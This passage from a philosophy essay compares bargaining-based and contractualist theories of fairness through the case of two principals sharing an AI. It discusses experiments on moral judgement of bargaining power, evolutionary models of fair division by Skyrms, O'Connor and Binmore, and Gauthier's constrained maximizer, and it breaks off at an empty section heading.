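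Suppose that Ben has inherited a second, weaker AI, which is worth 40 to him if he and Ada fail to agree. He has taken nothing from her, so the proviso lets him keep this advantage. The most that Ada can now claim is 80, since Ben will not accept less than 40. If each gets the same share t of the possible gain, Ada ends up with 80t and Ben with 40 + 60t. On the part of the frontier where Ben gets 100 − a/3, this gives

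40 + 60t = 100 − 80t/3,

so t is about 0.69. Ada gets 55.4 and Ben 81.5, where without the inheritance each would have had 66.7. If Ada has the painful illness described earlier, Ben's inheritance costs her another 34 minutes of severe pain every day.

It is hard to think of a reason Ben could give Ada for those 34 minutes. He could say that he needs the shared AI less than she does, but that seems to be a reason to give her more of it. Ada has a prudential reason to sign, because she gets nothing otherwise. But the second premise is plausible only if "reason" means a consideration that would make the terms fair to her, and strict contractarians deny that any such considerations exist before an agreement. Their disagreement is therefore with the third premise.

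A more moderate contractarian could accept the premise and argue that much bargaining power is not arbitrary. If Ben had built the second AI over several years while Ada spent her money on holidays, it would seem odd to ignore his work completely. People with good alternatives also often have useful skills, and others may have reason to want those skills rewarded. But a bargaining rule uses only the number 40, and the result is the same whether Ben built the AI, inherited it or won it in a lottery, so anyone who thinks the difference matters has to appeal to something outside the bargain.

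Ben can use his fallback in two ways, and one is much easier to defend. He can use it as a floor, by refusing any target that leaves him worse off than he would be with his own AI. That seems reasonable, at least when nobody's health is at stake, because accepting such a target would take something from him. He can also use it as a lever, to get more than he would have had if both of them had started from nothing. At (66.7, 66.7) he is already well above his floor, so the further 15 points come entirely from using the fallback as a lever.

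The musicians pose a different problem for the non-coercive baseline, because it isn't clear who is coercing whom. Each man's playing spoils the other's, and each would do better if the other moved out. Perhaps neither may play over the other without his consent, which would make silence the fallback. But under Braithwaite's rule, that would shift the advantage to Luke because he minds silence less, and he has done no more to earn it than Matthew had.

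### Will a target that ignores power last?

Suppose designers follow Scanlon's test in the case of Ada's illness and choose (100,0), so the shared AI removes all of her pain and makes no films for Ben. If Ben has his own AI, worth 40 to him, he will leave. Ada cannot keep the shared one running alone, so she goes back to five hours of pain a day. Offering Ben slightly more than 40 would have kept him in the agreement and reduced her pain to about an hour a day.

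This is a serious objection to building a shared AI without considering whether its principals will stay. A contractualist can accept the practical advice. Ada has a stronger complaint against a principle that drives Ben away than against one that leaves her with an hour of pain, so the contractualist test may itself favour some concession to Ben. But the concession would be a response to his unwillingness to help, and would not show that he was entitled to refuse.

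Stability also requires less than contractarians sometimes suggest. Once the designers have made a final offer, a self-interested Ben will accept any target that gives him more than 40. This covers the frontier from (0,100) almost to (80,40), including (66.7, 66.7). To get his 81.5, Ben has to persuade the others that he would turn down 66.7 and settle for 40, which a self-interested person would not do. He may still succeed if the talks have no fixed end, but then his extra points come from how the talks were organized, and the agreement would survive without them.

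Buchanan's reply that nobody has the authority to set aside the status quo has some force against a reformer who wants to impose a different target. It has less force against the argument about arbitrariness, which concerns whether the bargain justifies its result. For example, Luke can think his 17 evenings are unfair without claiming a right to take Matthew's trumpet.

The status quo is also not always clear enough to defer to. If Luke and Matthew have just moved in, somebody has to decide whether the fallback is noise or silence, and under Braithwaite's rule that decision settles which of them gets 26 evenings. One method is to predict what they would do without an agreement, but this needs a defence because it rewards whoever is better at putting up with a bad situation. The designers of a shared AI face similar decisions about who counts as a principal, which assets each principal may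 use in bargaining, and what happens to the AI while negotiations continue.

Bargaining theorists also have to pick a bargaining rule, and even with the fallback fixed, Matthew's share ranges from 60 to 93 percent depending on the rule. Each rule violates some condition that looks reasonable. Under Nash's rule, Ada got less after an upgrade made the AI better at serving her, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a rule of equal gains depends on a particular way of scaling utilities. Choosing among these rules requires a normative judgement. If nobody has the authority to make such judgements for other people, the objection counts against bargaining theorists too.

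### People with nothing to offer

The hardest test of the third premise is the case of someone with no bargaining power. Suppose Dana is severely disabled. She can neither contribute to Ada and Ben's AI nor disrupt it, but their use of it affects her care. Under the third premise her reasons count, but self-interested bargainers can ignore them.

Contractarians have tried to show that self-interested bargainers would include more people than critics expect. The philosopher Lawrence Becker argued in 2005 that bargainers have strategic reasons to include most disabled people and all of their carers. Many disabled people already contribute, and many others could with rehabilitation or accommodation, which everyone else would have reason to pay for. For people who cannot be rehabilitated, Becker proposed an insurance scheme that would guarantee decent care to anyone who needed it.

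The insurance scheme works well for people who do not yet know whether they will need it. Suppose a hundred people consider joining one, and care costs 1,000 a year. Ninety-nine of them have a one percent chance of needing care, so each can expect to cost the scheme 10. Dana is certain to need it and will cost the full 1,000. If everyone pays the same, the premium must be (99 × 10 + 1,000)/100, or 19.90. The other ninety-nine can cut their premium almost in half by leaving Dana out, so a self-interested bargainer who knows he is healthy has no reason to let her in.

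A contractualist can say that Dana could reasonably reject a scheme that excludes her, and that the others could not reasonably reject paying another 9.90. But if the healthy have to share the cost of Dana's bad luck, they may have to share the cost of every other kind, and the theory would become a general egalitarianism that many contractualists do not want. Contractualists can draw a line by comparing burdens, though as usual with Scanlon's test it will not be very precise. For example, 9.90 is little to pay for someone's basic care, but it might be too much to pay to compensate someone for a disappointing career.

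Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers took another approach, arguing that cooperation depends on trust because people who trust one another spend less on enforcement. Disabled people who rely on carers can contribute by setting aside their fear of neglect and helping to build a climate of trust. This is an attractive picture of many caring relationships, but it demands a lot of the most vulnerable person. It also makes Dana's claim depend on her temperament. If she were too frightened or too ill to trust anybody, she would again have nothing to offer.

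Exclusion also affects people who can contribute. Eva Kittay noted that bargainers tend to underestimate the needs of carers, whose work benefits people outside the contract. Many others could lose their standing if AI did most of the useful work, because their labour would give them less bargaining power. A theory that protects people only as contributors would then protect fewer of them, even though their needs and capacity to suffer would be the same.

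A contractarian can accept all this and say that we owe Dana charity, or that Ada and Ben may help her if they care to. That position is consistent, and no argument from self-interest will refute it. But it faces what Southwood described as a normativity objection. Under contractarian morality, wrongdoers have no reason to feel guilty, and at most a reason to be angry with themselves for acting irrationally. If Ada and Ben neglect Dana, they have not even been irrational. Anyone who thinks Ada and Ben have wronged her already accepts something close to the third premise.

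### What people think of the stronger party

In *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*, Le Pargneux and Cushman tested whether ordinary moral judgement treats bargaining power as arbitrary. They ran five preregistered experiments, publishing their predictions and planned analyses in advance. They recruited 3,025 people in the United States through an online platform and analysed the answers of the 2,802 who passed an attention check.

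Their participants read short stories in which two men could both gain if one of them did something unpleasant. In one story, Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well and Sam has dropped a cheap watch. To get both back, one man has to climb down into the mud while the other holds the rope. Frank has more to lose, so he has less bargaining power. In another story, two men share a canoe that holds one man's expensive camera and the other's lunch. In a third, two men rush to save their paintings from the rain, one of which took months and the other half an hour.

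The first four experiments used the same seven stories. In six, the men differed in their stakes, and in the seventh, about sharing a cab, they differed in how quickly each could get home without it. The fifth experiment used five new stories about people with unequal alternatives, such as a good volleyball player who could easily find another partner and a weak one who could not. Participants saw one of two versions of each story, chosen at random. In one version, the stronger man asked the other to do the job or refused to do it himself, and in the other version, the weaker man did so. Participants rated this behaviour from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 100 (extremely appropriate), with 50 as neutral.

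| Experiment | Behaviour judged | Stronger party | Weaker party | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asking the other to do it | 60.2 | 42.3 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Refusing to do it | 53.3 | 32.1 | 0.81 |
| 4 | Refusing, rated on five moral scales | 46.4 | 31.4 | 0.73 |
| 5a | Asking, with unequal alternatives | 54.3 | 52.0 | 0.13 |
| 5b | Refusing, with unequal alternatives | 39.9 | 32.9 | 0.44 |

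The effect size d is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The five scales in the fourth and fifth experiments covered appropriateness, goodness, rightness, praise or blame, and the man's character.

Participants consistently gave the stronger party more moral leeway, though they didn't exactly approve of him. They rated his refusals close to neutral in the second experiment and below neutral in the fourth and in part 5b. They more clearly thought badly of the weaker man for refusing. The size of the effect also varied a good deal between stories. It was largest (1.92 for refusals) in one about two colleagues, only one of whom would get a $100,000 bonus if they closed a deal. Among the first set of stories, it was smallest in the one about the paintings, where the difference for requests was not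 statistically significant.

The third experiment varied how much the weaker man had at stake. Frank had dropped a bracelet, a gold chain or a wedding ring, and the bonus was $1,000, $10,000 or $100,000. Le Pargneux and Cushman expected participants to judge a refusal more harshly as the stakes rose. The ratings hardly changed (d = 0.06), so participants seem to consider who is weaker but not how much weaker he is.

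Bargaining theory may fit this result better than they expected. Suppose the ring is worth 1,000 to Frank, the watch is worth 20 to Sam, and whoever climbs down loses 10. If Frank climbs down with probability p, the product of their gains is (1,000 − 10p)(10 + 10p). This is largest at p = 1, so under Nash's rule Frank always climbs down. The same is true if the ring is worth only 30. Once Frank has somewhat more at stake than Sam, raising the value of the ring does not change who should climb down.

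Gauthier's theory seems able to explain Le Pargneux and Cushman's findings, though they think it would struggle to because his starting point stops people from exploiting their bargaining power. The proviso would not restrain Sam, who had nothing to do with the loss of the ring. With the same numbers, Gauthier's rule equalizes the relative concessions when 10p/1,000 = 10(1 − p)/20, which sends Frank down the well about 98 percent of the time. The findings do count against theories that put bargainers behind a veil of ignorance and so give them equal power.

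However, people may not have been judging bargaining power at all. Frank benefits more from going down the well, and many people think that whoever benefits most from a job should do it. Scanlon's test could support the same verdict, since Sam could fairly complain about getting covered in mud mainly to rescue someone else's ring. The fifth experiment only partly separates these explanations, because a man with poor alternatives also gains more from the deal. Its effects were smaller, and in one story, about a heating system that failed before a snowstorm, the effect was slightly reversed. Participants were a little more favourable to a request from the man who had nowhere else to stay than to one from the man who did, though the difference was not statistically significant. Le Pargneux and Cushman suggest that he may have seemed to be asking for urgent help, in which case his need worked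 in his favour, as a contractualist would expect.

Le Pargneux and Cushman acknowledge that the experiments have other limits. The twelve stories all described single encounters between men with common American names, and the people judging them had nothing at stake. But because the participants were neutral observers, self-serving bias cannot explain why they sided with the stronger party. Earlier experiments with money had found that players in a strong position tend to see fairness in ways that suit themselves.

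The results therefore give some support to a contractarian description of moral judgement, in which people estimate what the parties would have agreed to and blame those who ask for more. They do not show that the stronger party deserves this leeway. Le Pargneux and Cushman make this distinction too, since they expect bargaining power to matter in psychological theories that descend from Hobbes, but not in Kantian theories about how people ought to act. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* similarly distinguishes explaining what a norm does from showing that anyone should follow it.

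Norms that favour the strong also call for particular care. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who studied the evolution of cooperation, found that almost any norm, including a bad one, can become stable if enough people are willing to punish those who break it. If weaker parties usually do the unpleasant jobs, observers may come to expect this and blame anyone who refuses. Their blame would help sustain the arrangement, but it would not be evidence that the arrangement is fair. An AI that learned its value target from such judgements would probably learn to expect more of the weaker party too, and its designers would still have to decide whether Luke should get only 17 evenings.

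## Evolution, the original position and the Nash bargain

Norms can be stable without being fair, but people do have norms of fairness. Several theorists have tried to explain these norms without moral premises. They assume that people copy whatever works for others, and ask which ways of dividing things would spread and last. If such an explanation worked, it would help contractarians with the problem that rationality alone doesn't pick out one bargain.

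### Dividing a cake

The simplest case comes from Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996). Two people find a cake to which neither has a better claim. They divide it by playing Nash's demand game, in which both get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole cake. Unlike Ada and Ben, they are in identical positions.

Nearly everyone demands half. When Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen asked people to divide a dollar, all of them split it evenly. Self-interest doesn't explain this, because it is compatible with any division, as it was for Ada and Ben. Skyrms thinks that a veil of ignorance doesn't explain it either. If a coin toss decides who gets which piece, people who care only about how much cake they can expect have no reason to prefer equal pieces to pieces of 99 and 1 percent. Rawls's parties would choose equal pieces because they guard against the worst outcome,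 but Skyrms asks why both should do so when only one of them can lose the toss.

He therefore moves the game into a large population, where each member has a fixed demand and meets others at random. Demands change in frequency according to the replicator dynamics, a rule that multiplies each strategy's share of the population by its average payoff divided by the population's average payoff. Strategies that do better than average spread at the expense of the rest. Biologists devised the rule to describe reproduction, but it also describes people who imitate others in proportion to their success.

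Suppose a third of the population is modest and demands one third of the cake, another third is fair and demands half, and the rest are greedy and demand two thirds. Modest people always get their third. Fair people get half unless they meet someone greedy, so they also average a third. Greedy people get something only from modest ones, and average two ninths. In the next round, the greedy fall to 25 percent of the population and the other two groups rise to 37.5 percent each. Fair people now do better than anyone else because they meet fewer greedy people, and they eventually take over.

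Other starting populations end in a trap. If half the people are modest and half are greedy, the modest always get a third of the cake, while the greedy get two thirds half the time and nothing otherwise, so both groups average a third. A few newcomers who demand half would average only a quarter, so they can't spread. This mixture wastes a third of the cake, yet nobody in it can do better by changing their demand.

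In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) tested how common such traps are by running the replicator dynamics from 100,000 random starting populations, with ten dimes to divide.

| Where the population ended up | Number of starts |
|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 dimes | 62,209 |
| Some demand 4, others 6 | 27,469 |
| Some demand 3, others 7 | 8,801 |
| Some demand 2, others 8 | 1,483 |
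| Some demand 1, others 9 | 38 |

With coarser or finer divisions of the money, equal division won in 57 to 63 percent of the starts. That result is a rather weak explanation for something almost everyone does. Occasional mistakes can help, because enough of them will move a population out of an unequal mixture. The economist Peyton Young showed that if mistakes are rare enough, a population will spend nearly all its time at equal division in the long run. But getting there may take a very long time. For a population of 10,000 to leave the 4-and-6 mixture, 1,334 greedy people would have to demand half at the same moment.

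### Like meeting like

Equal division does much better if people tend to meet others who make the same demand. In *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*, Skyrms considers a population where each person is paired with their own type a fifth of the time and with someone at random otherwise. The trap then shifts to five modest people for every three greedy ones. Both still average a third of the cake, but newcomers who demand half now average 0.35, because they sometimes meet each other. Equal division takes over from any start in which at least a few people demand half.

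Neighbourhoods can have the same effect. Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 players on a square grid, where each played against the eight players around them and then copied the most successful neighbour. Equal division took over in more than 99.5 percent of trials, after about 16 rounds on average. When players were instead matched with random opponents in every round, equal division took over in only about 69 percent of trials.

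The equal split spreads outward from clusters of fair players. Those just behind a cluster's edge deal only with one another and collect 40 dimes from their eight neighbours. A greedy player at the edge who demands six dimes gets nothing from his three fair neighbours, so he makes only 30 even if the other five are modest. Players at the edge therefore copy the fair strategy, and the cluster grows. *The (spatial) evolution of the equal split* proves a sufficient condition for this kind of convergence.

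But people also choose whom they deal with. Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999) point out in *Models and Reality* that greedy people would look for modest partners and avoid everyone else, which should make the unequal mixture more likely. They also doubt that our ancestors often had to make simultaneous demands and lost everything if the total was too high. And they question whether a habit of demanding half amounts to a sense of justice, since many people think that whoever needs a resource more, or did more to produce it, should get more of it. Skyrms claims only to have found "perhaps, the beginning of an explanation" of our concept of justice.

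### Unequal conventions between groups

In the models so far, nobody can tell one type of person from another. O'Connor (2022), in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, reviews what happens when people belong to visible groups and can treat outsiders differently. With ten units to divide and possible demands of three, five or seven, two groups can settle into equal division or into a convention where one group always demands seven from the other and gets it. A member of the poorer group who asked for five would get nothing, so no one can escape the convention alone.

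Such a convention is more durable than the greedy and modest mixture because it wastes nothing. Without visible groups, greedy people sometimes meet each other and lose the cake, which gives equal division an advantage. Once people can see each other's group, the unequal demands always add up to the whole cake. Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Peyton Young found that two groups with meaningless labels could end up sharing equally within each group and unequally between them. *Evolution and the Social Contract* (Skyrms 2007) reports that they saw this as the spontaneous emergence of social classes.

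Differences in power make the unequal conventions more likely. Justin Bruner and O'Connor gave one group a better payoff when bargaining fails. If its members get, say, two units from a breakdown, settling for three gains them only one, so they are slow to learn modest demands. Members of the other group learn faster because they have more to lose. LaCroix and O'Connor show in *Power by Association* that people who are not themselves disempowered can end up disadvantaged because of the group they belong to. Those who have dealt with a few powerful members of another group can come to make the same concessions to everyone else in it.

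Being in a minority can also be enough to put a group at a disadvantage. If one person in ten belongs to the smaller group and people meet at random, a minority member meets the majority in nine of ten encounters, while a majority member meets the minority in only one of ten. The minority therefore adapts sooner, often by learning to make safe, low demands, which the majority then learns to exploit. *The Cultural Red King Effect* (O'Connor 2019) explores this as an explanation for discrimination against minorities. The effect can reverse if high demands do better on average during the learning period, because the minority is then the first to learn to make them. In a laboratory experiment by Aydin Mohseni and colleagues, however, smaller groups tended to do worse.

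In the basic models, nobody coerces anyone and both groups do better than they would with no agreement, so Gauthier's proviso would not prevent the unequal conventions. Those conventions disappear if people can change groups, because those who are getting less will switch.

### Binmore's theory in four steps

Ken Binmore, the game theorist who criticized Gauthier's rule, thinks fairness norms are more than the conventions that happen to survive. *Natural Justice* (Binmore, 2005) condenses his earlier two-volume *Game Theory and the Social Contract* and tries to reconcile Rawls with Harsanyi by finding the environment that suits each.

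He first treats a social contract as an equilibrium of a repeated game. People meet again and again with no outside power to enforce their conventions, so a convention lasts only if each person does best by following it while the others do. Repetition makes cooperation possible. Suppose two people each get 2 per round if they both cooperate and 1 if they both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 3. If cheating ends all later cooperation, neither gains by cheating as long as there is at least an even chance of another round. According to the folk theorem, patient players who can monitor each other can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the minimum the others could hold them to.

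There are therefore too many equilibria, and the second step is to explain how people settle on the same one. In *The Origins of Fair Play*, Binmore (2007) argues that fairness evolved for this purpose in groups without leaders. His examples are small, such as who goes through a door first and how much each guest takes of a popular dish. People use fairness to choose among the stable outcomes that are also efficient. As Le Pargneux summarizes the theory, these outcomes tend to predominate because groups compete and people copy successful conventions.

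Third, Binmore claims that the device people use is a rough version of Rawls's original position. He traces it to sharing food. Vampire bats die after several nights without blood, and a bat that has fed will often regurgitate some for a hungry roostmate that has helped it before. Two human foragers with a similar arrangement would not know who would be lucky on a given day, so each would care about the unlucky person's share. Binmore thinks our ancestors extended this habit from imagining themselves on a bad day to imagining themselves as someone else. They may have done so partly by mistake, treating strangers as family.

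To choose from that position, a person must be able to say whether she would rather be Ada with 60 or Ben with 80. Binmore calls such judgements empathetic preferences. They don't require sympathy, since Ben can see that he would hate to be in Ada's position and still not want to help her. Harsanyi showed that, under mild conditions, these preferences amount to a rate of exchange between one person's units of utility and another's. Binmore expresses this rate by giving each person a number, called a social index. He thinks that within families the indices follow kinship, so a full cousin counts for one eighth as much as oneself, and that people learn the indices for strangers by imitating those they admire.

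In the fourth step, the parties strike a Nash bargain behind the veil, where they know these indices but not who they will turn out to be.

As evidence, Binmore cites hunter-gatherer societies on several continents that had no bosses and shared food, especially meat, very equally. He also cites psychological experiments where people thought it fair to divide gains in proportion to each person's worth. These findings fit his theory, but they would also fit a habit of sharing meat that didn't involve imagining a veil of ignorance. The economist Robert Sugden makes a similar objection with the example of two drivers at a crossroads. Whoever arrives first goes first, and nobody has to imagine being the other driver. Binmore replies that Rawls and Harsanyi noticed something real about how fairness norms work, though he accepts that his method is speculative.

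### Why enforcement changes the answer

Binmore calls the bargainers behind the veil John and Oskar. In the shared AI case, a coin toss will decide which of them is Ada and which is Ben. Suppose the social indices are equal, so a point for Ada counts the same as a point for Ben.

John would like the AI to serve only Ada if he turns out to be Ada, and only Ben if he turns out to be Ben. That would give him 100 and Oskar nothing, so the product of their gains would be zero. If they settle on (60,80) however the coin falls, each can expect ½ × 60 + ½ × 80 = 70, and the product is 4,900. No plan gives them more than 140 in total, so none has a larger product. The Nash bargain behind the veil is therefore the utilitarian outcome, where the sum of Ada's and Ben's utilities is largest.

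Now suppose that the coin makes John Ada. He has 60, but he wants another toss because it would be worth 70 to him. This doesn't matter if an outside power holds him to the deal. But Binmore thinks a self-policing procedure must give nobody a reason to cheat on it, and his theory lets each party demand a rerun. A deal then survives only if being Ada is worth the same as being Ben. This leads to the egalitarian outcome, (66.7, 66.7), where both gain equally. Doing without an enforcer lowers John's and Oskar's expected utility by about 3.3 points each.

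Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, gives the general formulas. With utilities a and b, social indices w_A and w_B, and starting points s_A and s_B, the utilitarian outcome maximizes

a/w_A + b/w_B,

while the egalitarian outcome is the point on the frontier where

(a − s_A)/w_A = (b − s_B)/w_B.

A larger index gives a person more under the egalitarian rule but less under the utilitarian one.

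Harsanyi and Rawls both assumed that people would honour the deal made behind the veil. Harsanyi appealed to moral commitment and Rawls to a natural duty, both of which Binmore calls invented enforcers. He thinks Harsanyi reasoned correctly from the assumption that the deal would be honoured, and that Rawls had a better sense of the outcome people would reach without that assumption. Since our ancestors had no real enforcer when they acquired a sense of fairness, Binmore expects that sense to be egalitarian.

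With equal indices, Ada and Ben's two outcomes match the Nash solution and Gauthier's, but this is specific to their example. Suppose the frontier were a straight line from (0,100) to (200,0), with bargaining still starting from (0,0).

| Rule | Original frontier | Straight frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, equal indices | (60, 80) | (200, 0) |
| Nash | (60, 80) | (100, 50) |
| Egalitarian, equal indices | (66.7, 66.7) | (66.7, 66.7) |
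| Gauthier | (66.7, 66.7) | (100, 50) |

Nash's and Gauthier's rules don't depend on the units in which each person's utility is measured, so doubling the range of Ada's utility doubles the utility she gets. Binmore's two rules require a comparison between her units and Ben's.

### If the shared AI is the outside power

In *The Origins of Fair Play*, Binmore considers a government that acts as an "omnipotent but benign power" and enforces what people decide under fair conditions. Harsanyi's argument gives such a government a reason to be utilitarian, but Binmore adds that the argument fails if officials have interests of their own.

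A shared AI might come closer to being such a power than any government does. If the AI could enforce Ada and Ben's deal and neither could interfere with it, they would choose (60,80) behind the veil. If Ada could shut the AI down on learning that she would get only 60, they would choose (66.7,66.7) instead. A company that could quietly retrain the AI would be in the same position as Binmore's self-interested officials, and the utilitarian argument would fail again.

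A better enforcer does not necessarily protect the person who does worse. On the straight frontier, Ben gets 66.7 from a self-policing deal and nothing from an enforced one.

The AI's power to enforce agreements makes the utilitarian outcome possible, but we also need a reason for it to enforce an imaginary bargain instead of a real one. Ada and Ben never met behind a veil, and no coin decided who they are. The AI could hold Ada to a contract she signed, but she would have signed it knowing that she was Ada. Harsanyi and Rawls had moral reasons to favor the imaginary bargain, but Binmore has given those up.

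### Does an evolved norm have any authority?

Even if Binmore is right about where fairness came from, Ada can still ask why she should follow it. Barrett and colleagues note that Skyrms sets out to explain our ethical intuitions, not to justify them. Skyrms agrees. He wrote in 2007 that an evolutionary analysis "does not tell you what to do" and that existing social contracts are "not altogether admirable".

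O'Connor's survey makes the objection harder to avoid, because the same kind of process that produces equal division also produces conventions where one group takes seven tenths of everything. If having evolved were enough to justify a norm, it would justify those conventions too. If we accept equal division but reject the others, we must be relying on some standard that doesn't come from the evolutionary account.

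Binmore accepts most of this. He says that neither he nor anyone else has any source of moral authority. He sees his ideas about a better society as accidents of his upbringing, like other people's, but he still holds them, and he thinks people with similar aims can work together to change the social contract. He defends the original position on practical grounds, as "a tool supplied by Nature" that we may as well use.

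That position is consistent and may be enough for principals who already want to settle things fairly, but it gives Ben no reason to use the tool if he would do better by raiding Ada's computing power. Contractualists will say that Ada still has a complaint against Ben. Binmore can say only that he, Ada and enough others might dislike the raids and be able to stop them.

It is also unclear whether everyday fairness can guide the choice of a value target for an AI that thousands of people share, which is very different from dividing a dish at dinner. Binmore stresses that our sense of fairness did not evolve for large-scale problems. He compares people who apply moral rules in the wrong setting to a young jackdaw that Konrad Lorenz saw going through the motions of bathing on a marble tabletop. He still hopes that we can adapt everyday fairness to large reforms, but he gives no test for telling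 when the adaptation has worked.

### Past power in the social indices

Binmore says the standards people use to compare one another will reflect the power structure of their society. Suppose Ada belongs to a group that has long counted for less, and her social index is half of Ben's. The egalitarian rule then gives her 42.9 and him 85.7. If she has the painful illness, she is left with almost three hours of severe pain a day, compared with 1 hour 40 minutes if their indices were equal. She and Ben could complete the exercise behind the veil in good faith and still get this result.

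The starting point also reflects past power, because Binmore measures gains from the existing state of affairs. If Ben's raids have left them at (−20,20), equal indices lead to (45,85). Both gain 65 points, but Ada ends up almost 22 points lower than she would have without the raids.

Binmore argues that as long as circumstances stay the same, social evolution will also adjust the indices until the egalitarian outcome coincides with the Nash solution. For Ada and Ben starting from (0,0), that means indices in the ratio 3 to 4 and an outcome of (60,80). But he treats the Nash solution as a prediction of what they would get by bargaining face to face with whatever power they have, so over time his fairness norm comes to recommend the outcome they would have reached without it.

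The egalitarian rule makes a difference mainly when circumstances have just changed. For example, after the upgrade that lets Ada have 50 without Ben losing anything, face-to-face bargaining under Nash's rule would immediately cut her from 60 to 50. With the old indices of 3 and 4, the egalitarian rule keeps her at 60, and she loses the ten points only as the indices adjust. This temporary protection comes from the previous balance of power, and in another case it could just as easily favour Ben.

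*On the evolutionary origins of equity* notes that Ehud Kalai, who studied proportional bargaining, left open what the proportions should be, and it proposes a different source for them. In its model, people can choose their partners, and their prospects with other partners determine the proportions. That explains why someone might get more than an equal share, but a person with poor prospects elsewhere would still get less.

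Binmore answers that fairness helps people coordinate on one of the many ways of balancing power, and was never a substitute for power. He thinks that telling people how they ought to compare one another only confuses reformers who might otherwise achieve something. Nobody will support a reform for the sake of fairness if its results seem unfair by their existing standards. He suggests that a campaign against slavery would have been pointless in ancient Greece, since even Aristotle believed that nature had made some people slaves.

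Binmore may be right about what was achievable then. But people's standards for comparing one another change, perhaps partly because of arguments about what those standards should be. O'Connor's models suggest that changes in behaviour and power matter more than moral education. This supports Binmore's practical advice, but it doesn't show that the old standards deserve deference.

The advice is also hard to apply to a new AI. Cultural evolution sets the indices that strangers use for one another without anyone choosing them, but a developer who builds Binmore's rule into a shared AI has to choose two numbers. The developer could copy the indices that people already use or set the two equal. If Ada's group counts for half under the existing indices, she would lose almost 24 points when they are copied, and she could reasonably ask the developer to justify that loss.

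## Keeping the bargain, and a shared AI as its enforcer

Whatever rule Ada and Ben use to reach an agreement, one of them may later do better by breaking it. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes raises this problem through a "Foole" who says in his heart that "there is no such thing as justice". The Foole accepts that people make covenants and call it unjust to break them. His question, known as the compliance problem, is why it should be unreasonable for people to break a covenant when they would benefit from it, especially if they are strong enough to ignore others' anger.

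Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, distinguishes a political answer to the Foole from a moral one. Hobbes gave the political answer, a sovereign powerful enough to punish anyone who breaks a covenant. Gauthier wanted a moral answer, in which rational people would hold themselves to fair agreements. Gauthier could build on Hobbes's other reply to the Foole, that a known covenant-breaker can expect a peaceful society to take him in only by mistake.

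Suppose Ada and Ben have agreed on a value target for their AI, and each has promised not to retrain it in secret. The payoffs below use a new scale, where 0 is each person's worst outcome and 1 is their best.

| (Ada, Ben) | Ben keeps the deal | Ben cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Ada keeps the deal | (2/3, 2/3) | (0, 1) |
| Ada cheats | (1, 0) | (1/3, 1/3) |

If Ben keeps the deal, Ada gets 1 by cheating and 2/3 by keeping it. If he cheats, she gets 1/3 by cheating and 0 by keeping it. Ben faces the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which each does better by cheating whatever the other does, but if both cheat, they get 1/3 each instead of 2/3.

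Dealing with each other repeatedly can help Ada and Ben keep the deal, but not if both know when their dealings will end. Suppose the AI will run for exactly ten months. Neither can be punished later for cheating in the tenth month, so both will cheat then, whatever happens in the ninth. They therefore have no reason to keep the deal in the ninth month, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier month. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* adds that real people seldom cheat in this way until the last few rounds. Repeated dealings may also fail if the AI is powerful, because secretly retraining it once might give Ben lasting control, and Ada would then have no later round in which to punish him.

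### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

A straightforward maximizer always chooses what is best for himself, so he cheats in a prisoner's dilemma. Gauthier's constrained maximizer keeps agreements, but only with people she expects to keep them too, and only when the result is close to a fair bargain and better for her than no cooperation.

She would keep the deal even if she were never going to meet Ben again, so she isn't simply protecting her reputation. She benefits because other people can tell what she is like and let her into agreements that exclude cheats. In an early article, Gauthier assumed that people could see one another's dispositions perfectly. After Parfit pointed this out, Gauthier assumed only that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions fairly accurately but not with certainty.

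How accurate do these judgements have to be? Let u″ be each party's payoff when both cooperate and u′ the payoff when neither does. Someone who cheats a cooperator gets 1, and the cooperator gets 0. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, p the chance that two of them cooperate when they meet, and q the chance that a cheat exploits a constrained maximizer when they meet.

A constrained maximizer meets another with probability r. They gain u″ − u′ each if they cooperate, which happens with probability p. She meets a cheat with probability 1 − r, and loses u′ if he exploits her, which happens with probability q. Her expected payoff is therefore

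u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′.

A cheat gains 1 − u′ if he meets a constrained maximizer and exploits her. In every other case he gets u′, so his expected payoff is

u′ + rq(1 − u′).

The constrained maximizer does better if

rp(u″ − u′) > rq(1 − u′) + (1 − r)qu′.

Dividing both sides by rq(u″ − u′) gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)].

The first fraction on the right is the gain from cheating a cooperator divided by the gain from cooperating. Cheating always brings the larger gain, so this fraction is always above 1, and p must be larger than q even if cheats are very rare. The second fraction reflects what constrained maximizers lose to cheats, and it grows as cheats become more common.

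With Ada and Ben's payoffs, u′ is 1/3 and u″ is 2/3, and the right-hand side becomes 2 + (1 − r)/r.

| Share of constrained maximizers | p/q must exceed | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 2.1 | 68% |
| 1 in 2 | 3 | 75% |
| 1 in 10 | 11 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 101 | 99% |

The last column comes from a simple model in which everyone judges other people's dispositions correctly with the same probability d. Two people make a deal only if each expects the other to keep it. Two constrained maximizers therefore make a deal if both judge correctly, so p = d². A cheat exploits a constrained maximizer if the cheat judges correctly and the constrained maximizer does not, so q = d(1 − d). The ratio p/q is then d/(1 − d).

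Suppose people can tell constrained maximizers from cheats four times in five. If half the population are constrained maximizers, they average 0.41 and cheats average 0.39. If only a tenth are, they average 0.31 and cheats average 0.34. Constrained maximizers in the second population would do better never to cooperate, which would give them about 0.33. When they are few, they therefore need to be very good judges of character.

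### Objections to the argument

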